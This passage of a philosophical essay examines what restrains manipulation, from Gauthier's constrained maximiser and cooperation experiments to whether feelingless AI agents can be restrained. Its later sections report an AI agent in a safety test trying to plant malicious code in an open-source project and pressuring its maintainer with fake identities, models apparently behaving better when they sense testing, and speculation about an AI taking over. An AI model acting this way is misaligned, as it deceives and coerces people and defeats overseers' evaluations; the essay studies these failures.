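The laws would do less about Irving. A court can punish someone for selling a flat that doesn't exist, but it would struggle to decide whether Irving was sulking on purpose, and most people wouldn't want it to try. The devils would also have to act as their own judges and police. Kant had noted this difficulty in a 1784 essay, writing that man is an animal who needs a master, and that any master he finds will be another animal who needs one. Devils of similar ability might manage to watch each other, but one who could fool all the judges would have little to fear from the constitution.

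### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by showing that a rational person with no concern for others would still become someone who keeps agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them.

Suppose Irving and Tonya run separate shops and agree to warn each other about bad suppliers. Each does best by misleading the other while getting honest warnings, and worst by being honest while being misled. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each gains by misleading the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so they end up worse off than if both had been honest.

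Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, explains Gauthier's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever serves him best given what others are doing. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. If nobody can tell the two types apart, the straightforward maximiser does better, because he can exploit everyone who trusts him. But if everyone can see which type each person is, no constrained maximiser will trust him, and he misses out on every worthwhile agreement.

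Real people are somewhere in between. Gauthier calls them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their character with more success than guesswork but without certainty. To work out when honesty pays among translucent people, he gives the best outcome, exploiting an honest partner, a value of 1, and the worst, suffering exploitation, a value of 0. The other symbols are:

- u′, the value to each person when neither cooperates;
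- u″, the value to each when both cooperate, which lies between u′ and 1;
- r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population;
- p, the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate;
- q, the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

A constrained maximiser can expect u′, plus what she gains from successful cooperation, minus what she loses to exploiters:

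u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser can expect u′ plus what he gains by exploiting people:

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first is larger than the second only if

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first fraction on the right compares what an exploiter gains with what cooperators gain. The second accounts for the harm that exploiters do to honest people, and it grows as honest people get rarer. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is honest, the fractions are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is honest, p must be more than eleven times q.

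If we keep the first set of values and assume that honest people recognise each other 60% of the time, the effect of better deception is easy to see.

| q | p/q | Expected value of being constrained | Expected value of being straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

When exploiters succeed one time in ten, honesty pays. When they succeed three times in ten, it doesn't, although nobody's values have changed.

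The table assumes that all exploiters are equally good at deceiving people. Suppose instead that q is 0.1 for everyone but Irving. The others still do best by being honest, but Irving will do better by cheating if he can fool more than a quarter of the honest people he meets. He could also use his skill to convince honest people that they can trust him. If they always recognised him as honest when he was, honesty would be worth 0.48 to him, and he would have to fool more than 45% of them to do better by cheating. Social skill can therefore make honesty more rewarding for him, but cheating will still be more rewarding if he can fool enough people.

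Some critics think the argument fails even when the numbers are favourable. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that it can work for one person joining a population of people who simply follow rules, but not for a population where everyone chooses rationally. Another objection applies after Tonya has given her honest warning. It may have been rational for Irving to become a man who keeps his word, since otherwise she would not have dealt with him. But now he has what he wanted, and keeping his side of the agreement will only cost him money. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, for example if looking crazy would stop a robber from threatening you, but that the later acts are still irrational. If he is right, Irving has a reason to become trustworthy but no reason to remain so once it stops benefiting him.

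### Ways of being believed

Feelings could solve this last problem, because a man who would hate himself for cheating doesn't recalculate after Tonya has done her part. Such feelings can also win him partners, as Robert Frank argued, but only if other people can see them. Frank pointed to blushing and to facial muscles that most people can't move at will. If anyone could fake these signs, cheats would do so, and people would soon ignore the signs.

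Frank did not expect the signs to be perfect. When almost everyone is honest, people have little reason to check, so a few cheats can do well. As cheats become more common, checking more closely becomes worthwhile. He therefore expected honest people and cheats to continue to coexist.

There is some evidence that people can recognise a trustworthy partner. In 1993, Frank and two colleagues reported that students who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But people are poor at spotting individual lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. With accuracy that low, Gauthier's condition could easily fail for a practised liar.

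A manipulator who believes his own story is even harder to detect. Janice's father really is afraid of New York, so studying his face would not show Janice that he was treating her unfairly.

Bostrom suggests a more drastic way of winning trust. An agent that others don't trust may miss out on valuable deals, so it could have a reason to make keeping its word one of its *final* goals and let others verify the change. The external restraint would in effect produce an internal one, because the agent would then want to keep its promises even when it could safely break them. It would also have a reason to protect this goal from change, as it would its other final goals.

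People can't open their minds for inspection like this, though they attempt something similar when they swear oaths or join strict religious communities. The method also secures only what the other party thinks to ask for. If Tonya insists that Irving become a man who never breaks a promise, he can still make her feel guilty. An agent that changed its goals only to win trust would have reason to make the smallest change that satisfied its partners, and a clever agent would be better at finding that change.

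### Clever players and long games

Fear of losing a partner restrains only those who look ahead, so intelligence might strengthen this restraint. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested people's intelligence, separated the higher scorers from the lower, and had the members of each group play games with each other.

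In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated got 48 units each per round, and two who defected got 25 each. Someone who defected against a cooperative partner got 50 and left the partner with 12. The same two people played repeatedly until the game ended at random. Defecting on a cooperative partner therefore brought 2 extra units immediately, but if the partner never cooperated again, the defector got 23 fewer units in every later round. With a partner who would respond that way, cooperating is better whenever the chance of another round is above 8%.

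More intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. Agreeableness and conscientiousness, the traits one might expect to matter most, had only a temporary effect. Proto and colleagues had expected less intelligent players to sometimes neglect their own strategies and take the short-term gain, much as people in other experiments can repeat an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it.

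The benefit of intelligence was strong in games where players could gain now but lose more later. The researchers expected it to disappear in games without this trade-off, such as the *stag hunt*, where abandoning a cooperative partner brings an immediate loss. In a 2014 version of the work, the same economists reported that the groups did not differ when each game was likely to end sooner, which left players with less future gain to protect. Clever players seem to have cooperated largely because it benefited them, as Hume's knave would.

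But intelligent people sometimes cooperate even when a game won't be repeated. Proto and colleagues describe research by Burks and others in which people played a trust game only once. Those with higher IQs handed over more money when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't, whereas a purely selfish player would have returned nothing to either.

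*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found that groups of mixed ability cooperated more overall than groups separated by ability. Players with lower intelligence scores did better in mixed groups than among themselves, while those with higher scores did worse. These averages show no sign that the higher scorers gained by exploiting the others.

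Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence scores, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, in which the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best, at least when the two outcomes weren't very unequal. People who know they are the more intelligent player may be less willing to take turns.

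The experiments show that intelligent people are better at seeing when exploitation will lose them a useful partner. But the players could only choose between two actions, so they could not flatter or frighten each other. Someone who is being manipulated often doesn't know it, and then she has no reason to leave.

### The other side of the arms race

The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins thought of communication as a contest in which signalers and their targets both evolve. In their view, animals signal to influence others, not to inform them. The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman, writing in Nautilus, gives the example of a pregnant mouse that smells an unfamiliar male. Her pregnancy ends, and she can soon conceive with him. Dawkins argued that we can see the male as using his scent to manipulate her body, although her response may also be in her own interest.

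When responding to a signal is against the receiver's interest, sender and receiver enter an arms race like the one Trivers expected between cheats and the people who spot them. Krebs and Dawkins expected signals in this case to be loud, exaggerated and repetitive, like advertisements, because the sender has to overcome the receiver's reluctance. They thought quiet signals would be enough when both sides benefit.

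In an arms race, skill matters only relative to the other side's. If everyone became twice as good at both deceiving people and detecting deception, manipulation might be no more common than before. But the two sides may not have equally strong reasons to improve. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that a fox that loses the chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses it dies, which favours the rabbit. Cuckoos have an advantage over the birds they fool, because every cuckoo must fool another bird to grow up, while many of those birds never meet a cuckoo. Professional swindlers have a similar advantage, because they practise every day on people who may meet only one swindler in their lives.

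Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people are well equipped to resist manipulation. They reasoned that people would have stopped listening to others long ago if they usually lost by believing what they were told, so they must have ways of avoiding the worst information. *Epistemic Vigilance* describes how people consider whether a speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and check what he says against what they already believe.

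Mercier and Sperber also think we judge other people's arguments more strictly than our own. In a 2016 experiment, Mercier and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Later they showed each participant one of the participant's own explanations as if it came from somebody else. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. If Tonya judges Irving's arguments this strictly, he may find it easier to convince himself that she should stay than to convince her.

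In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argued that people are much less gullible than we tend to think, and that most propaganda and advertising have little effect. He thinks people more often err by rejecting something true than by accepting something false. His argument is reassuring about manipulation by strangers, whom people already distrust.

Vigilance works less well against people we know. When Irving sends Tonya accurate news stories about burglaries in the city where she has a job offer, he passes both tests, because the stories are true and he is her friend. She would have to notice that he never sends good news. She could then reason that twenty stories picked for being bad show little about the city. Vigilance also doesn't help Janice, who believed her father's claim that he would be sick with worry, and was probably right to, but needed to be able to tolerate feeling guilty.

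### When one side far outmatches the other

Hobbes's argument depends on people being roughly equal. He writes in *Leviathan* that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were nearly equal in mental ability too. According to Moehler, modern versions of the theory also assume that people are by nature equal enough to threaten each other.

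If one party is far more capable, the restraints in this section fail together. The more capable party's chance of detection falls towards zero, so the penalty needed to deter him grows without limit. In Gauthier's terms, q rises for him. He may also gain less from cooperating, because a much weaker partner has little to offer. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.4 to him instead of 2/3, with the other values unchanged, p would have to be fifteen times q instead of three times. Repeated interaction doesn't restrain him either if his partners never learn why they keep losing.

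Hume accepted this conclusion. He imagined a rational species living among us, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them, so their safety would depend entirely on our kindness.

Weaker parties can join together, as Hobbes suggested. Tonya might not notice that Irving's sympathy is false, but her sister may have heard him say something different, and a former girlfriend may recognise the routine. A manipulator who can fool any one person will find it harder to fool several who compare notes, because he has to keep his stories consistent. He can respond by keeping them apart, which may be why manipulative people so often try to separate their victims from their friends. A clever enough manipulator might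 also turn the group's members against each other.

People can protect themselves without detecting manipulation. Someone who never buys anything from a caller doesn't have to judge how honest each caller is. European consumer law gives people fourteen days to cancel many purchases made by phone or online, so a salesman gains less by catching them in a weak moment. If a rule like this led half of the skilful salesman's customers to cancel, his average gain would fall from £3,000 to £1,500. That is still more than his expected loss of £1,000, so deterring him would also take a higher chance of detection or a bigger penalty. Such rules also have drawbacks. If Tonya refused to discuss her plans with anyone who has a stake in them, she would lose the advice of everyone who knows her well.

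Another possible restraint is scrutiny by someone as capable as the manipulator. A patient can't easily tell whether her doctor is frightening her into an operation she doesn't need, but a second surgeon can. This works only if the second surgeon doesn't profit from the operation.

The largest gap in ability most people ever experience is between a parent and a small child. A four-year-old can't catch her mother in a careful lie, punish her for it, or leave for another family. Teachers, relatives and courts watch parents to some extent, but they see very little of what happens at home, so most of the time the child depends on her mother's love for protection.

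## Can an agent without human feelings be restrained from manipulating?

An artificial agent may lack human feelings such as a mother's love, guilt, shame and pity. This makes it the clearest case of an agent that can manipulate others without the restraints that people inherit or learn.

Perhaps such an agent couldn't manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires thoughts or intentions that machines lack. Noggle's 1996 account allows this reply, because it says a manipulator tries to move the victim away from what the manipulator considers her ideal condition, and a program may have no view about what Tonya ideally ought to believe or feel. On Klenk's view, manipulation requires much less. Suppose a program picks whichever messages are most likely to keep Tonya in town. It has an aim, at least in the sense that a chess program aims at checkmate, and unless someone designed it otherwise,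 it picks messages without regard to whether they show her any good reasons to stay.

A tobacco company has no feelings apart from those of its employees, but few people would deny that it could manipulate its customers. Tonya needs the same protection whatever we call the program's behaviour. If it sends her only stories about burglaries, her view of the city will be as distorted as if Irving had chosen them.

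### Restraint by agreement

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) argues that agents without feelings could still live by shared norms. They would need to be able to regulate their own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and make agreements or commitments. They could then see that everyone gains if everyone accepts certain limits, and keep to them. Railton thinks guilt, loyalty and forgiveness greatly help people to do this but aren't essential to it.

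Railton compares agents without human feelings to corporations, governments and universities. These have no unified consciousness or emotions, yet they plan, sign contracts and hold themselves to norms. They also have abilities that no individual has, and outsiders often can't find out how they reached a decision. People have learned to deal with them by building other institutions to counter them, though he calls this a work in progress.

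The comparison with corporations is less reassuring than it looks, because corporations consist of people. An employee who would be ashamed to frighten pensioners can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, but an artificial agent has no such employees inside it.

Railton also hopes for more than a bargain. He thinks an artificial agent could work out Tonya's goals from her behaviour, without reliving her feelings, and give those goals *intrinsic weight*, meaning that they would count for their own sake when it compared possible actions. Railton gives no formula, but in a simple version the agent would choose the action with the highest total of

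benefit to its own goal + w × benefit to Tonya's goals,

where w is the weight. Suppose a trick would gain the agent 10 and cost Tonya 20, and the alternative is to do nothing. If w is 0, the agent will use the trick however well it understands her. If w is above 0.5, it won't. The weight does the work of affective empathy, but it also has one of empathy's weaknesses. If the agent calculates that a trick would make Tonya better off, the weight will count in favour of the trick, unless deciding for herself is one of the goals it includes.

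Railton thinks a machine could acquire this kind of concern by learning, much as children do. Infants start out curious and ready to trust, and experience teaches them whom to trust and how much. They need to predict what adults will do, so they learn what adults want and intend. Toddlers help strangers who are struggling with a task, even without a reward, and three- and four-year-olds resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton suggests that people use the same general abilities to understand others and to respond to what matters ethically. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's ability to respond to ethical concerns without damaging its ability to understand people.

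He also describes informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a large man on the far side of the track, who can't see it coming. The man will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will see the same gesture, step onto the track and die. Between 60% and 70% of students said you should not beckon, while 70% to 90% said you should wave. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving.

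Beckoning someone to their death means tricking them, which makes it closer to manipulation than most trolley cases are. Railton suggests that students judge it partly by asking what kind of person would do it. The students also expected to feel ashamed if they had beckoned, but a machine could predict that shame accurately and still beckon.

Infants also start with a readiness to cooperate, which someone would have to build into a machine. That readiness could then weaken if the machine learned that it could safely fool people. Railton suggests that even superintelligent machines should see that humans are more valuable as partners than as servants, but he admits that this is speculation. A machine that far outmatched us might gain very little from the partnership.

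Railton argues that ethical and general abilities are connected, citing research in which psychopaths had poor attention, impulse control and foresight. But in Michels's data, lower intelligence went mainly with the impulsive side of psychopathy, not with charm and manipulativeness. Railton's point about Machiavellians is stronger. They can do well by exploiting honest people, but he says that no known human community consists mostly of people who play trust games as they do, and he thinks exploiters are bad at building shared knowledge. These are good reasons for a community to want honest members, but they don't give a lone exploiter a reason to become honest.

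### Byrnes's two rewards

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI safe, is much less hopeful about agents that lack human social drives. In his view, the brain learns from a signal called *reward*. People come to want whatever brings positive reward, such as eating when hungry, and to avoid whatever brings negative reward, such as pain. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes two rewards that he thinks explain much of human morality. *Sympathy Reward* makes us feel good when another person seems happy and bad when they seem miserable. *Approval Reward* makes us feel good when another person seems to think well of us and bad when they seem to think badly of us.

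Both can work when Tonya isn't there. Byrnes explains how with the example of a large spider. If negative reward came only from seeing the spider, a person could feel better by closing his eyes, and he would soon learn to do that. Byrnes thinks the brain also produces it in situations that resemble seeing the spider, such as knowing it is nearby. In the same way, Irving can feel bad just from imagining what Tonya would think if she knew about his tricks. Byrnes thinks this is how people come to take pride in being honest or helpful.

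Sympathy Reward would be an unreliable restraint by itself. It gives people a reason to relieve someone's suffering, but also a reason to look away, to think of the sufferer as an enemy or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. It even gives them some motive to secretly put an antidepressant in an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing this. He also points out that sympathy makes people easier to manipulate, as happened to Janice when her father told her how frightened he would be.

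In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines an AI that learns as the human brain does but has neither reward. He expects it to behave like a "ruthless sociopath", lying and cheating whenever that helps it get what it wants. Giving it the goal of pleasing people would not solve this. If it wanted people to be pleased with its answers immediately, it would try to convince them without caring whether it was right. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, Byrnes thinks it would try to take over the world and brainwash them.

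Much of this is conjecture. The brain circuit that Byrnes thinks produces both rewards is hypothetical, and he often argues from introspection. Unempathic people are also only slightly more aggressive than others on average, so losing one restraint doesn't usually turn someone into a sociopath. Byrnes could reply that most of these people still want approval, whereas his imagined AI wants neither approval nor anyone's happiness. But a machine might have a restraint that no human has, such as a fixed weight on other people's goals. His prediction is about a hypothetical machine that nobody has given such a restraint, not today's language models, which learn a great deal from human writing.

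Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would serve much the same purpose as Railton's intrinsic weight. Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a signal in a learning process, and he hasn't decided whether a machine would need human-like emotions for his proposal to work. He and Railton disagree mainly about how machines would come to have concern for others. Railton hopes they could develop it by learning among cooperative partners, while Byrnes thinks programmers would have to design the right rewards and don't yet know how.

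### Honesty without the risk of getting caught

Byrnes worries that Approval Reward might restrain only those who could get caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. This works because there is nearly always some chance of being caught. A far more capable agent could find lies that nobody would ever discover, and then it might not picture being caught or feel ashamed. If it wanted admiration, it might also brainwash people into admiring it.

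He finds a partial answer in his own reactions. He minds getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't be very bothered, but he hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. He concludes that he cares more about living up to his picture of himself as honest and correct than about disapproval. People can also want to look good to a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash.

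But pride may fade without occasionally experiencing real approval or shame, and people with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble. However, one politician is weak evidence, and Lee's power was never absolute.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that an agent can stay honest despite an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it acquires honesty in the right way. He compares two ways of becoming a proud wine expert. One man learns about wine because people he admires like it, while another loves the taste and comes to admire people who share his interest. Byrnes fears that a machine that learned from a particular person's approval would be like the first man and would learn to *seem* honest, because seeming honest wins approval and is easier to learn than honesty. He would prefer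 to start with a machine that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things, and hopes it would grow proud of sharing the truth.

He admits that the plan sounds convoluted. It might also prevent lying better than it prevents manipulation, since a machine proud of its accuracy could still send Tonya twenty true stories about burglaries.

### Whether people expect a cleverer machine to be kinder

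Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. In the five main studies, British adults read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that the agent had extremely high or very low intelligence. Others read that a breakthrough, such as a pill for Tom, had raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman.

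People generally expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. This would make sense if they only meant that it would understand moral rules better. So in three of the studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked participants separately about the agent's moral knowledge and about its motivation to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

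People expected greater intelligence to improve moral knowledge most, but also to improve moral motivation. In one study, ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points on a seven-point scale after the breakthrough, compared with about 0.84 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

In the last study, however, people expected greater intelligence to make Tom and OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The descriptions may also have exaggerated the link, because an AI with very low intelligence sounds as if it would be bad at everything, including being fair.

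Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions, but they credit this largely to developers' safety work. Someone who trusts a model because it is intelligent may therefore be right to do so, but for the wrong reason, and could be badly mistaken about a model whose developers skipped that work. Misplaced trust would also weaken an external restraint, people's wariness, just as machines became better at manipulating them.

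### Fake accounts and a real developer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person during a safety test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had given them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

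Fake supporters give a false impression of what other people think and make it harder to say no. The episode therefore involved both trickery and pressure, and would count as attempted manipulation under most definitions philosophers have proposed.

It is less clear whether the model took the maintainer for a real person outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the website it was using was probably real, but apparently treated the developers as part of the evaluation. If so, it was closer to acting out a threat than to knowingly bullying a real person.

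Similar confusion arose in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often. But when they asked it separately about such attacks, it often answered that they would be harmful. Anthropic's own assessment, published the same month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

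These results make it hard to blame the incident entirely on a misunderstanding, although the model may have given little weight to what the researchers told it, since testers often invent details. The model may have disregarded the maintainer's interests without trying to hurt anyone, which is enough for manipulation on Klenk's view. The Record also reports that AISI urged caution because its own test design had partly enabled the incident. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

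Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Their developers may have made them more honest, or the models may behave better when there are signs that someone is watching. In some conditions, Batson's participants also stopped cheating on the coin flip when there was a mirror in the room.

AI models can manipulate people in ordinary conversations too. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to, and did so much more often when the researchers asked it to. A model's restraint therefore depends partly on its instructions.

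### A model's answers and its conduct

Someone who had only asked Mythos 5 whether such attacks were harmful might have concluded that it was safe. Such a question tests what a model can recognise as wrong when it gains nothing from a wrong answer. During the cyber test, the model had a task to complete, and manipulating the maintainer might have helped. Similarly, psychopathic prisoners condemned deliberate harm as much as other prisoners did, although they were much more manipulative and callous.

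Training can widen the gap between what a model says about manipulation and what it does. Developers often train models on people's judgements of their responses, and Myers and Everett point out that this produces behaviour people prefer, which is different from concern for their welfare. If Byrnes is right that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, a model could learn to give excellent answers about manipulation long before it learned not to manipulate.

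Good conduct in a test can also mislead. The model may not have found a manipulative method, may not have needed one, or may have detected the test. Bad conduct may be too rare to show up in a few runs. At AISI's overall rate of 10 runs in 122, a tester would have about a 43% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

Researchers therefore need to observe models over many runs in which manipulation would help them, while varying whether the target seems real and whether anyone seems to be watching. Asking the models about their values is still useful, because the answers help explain what went wrong. A model that can't recognise that using fake supporters deceives people may need better moral knowledge. If it recognises this and uses them anyway, more knowledge probably won't help.
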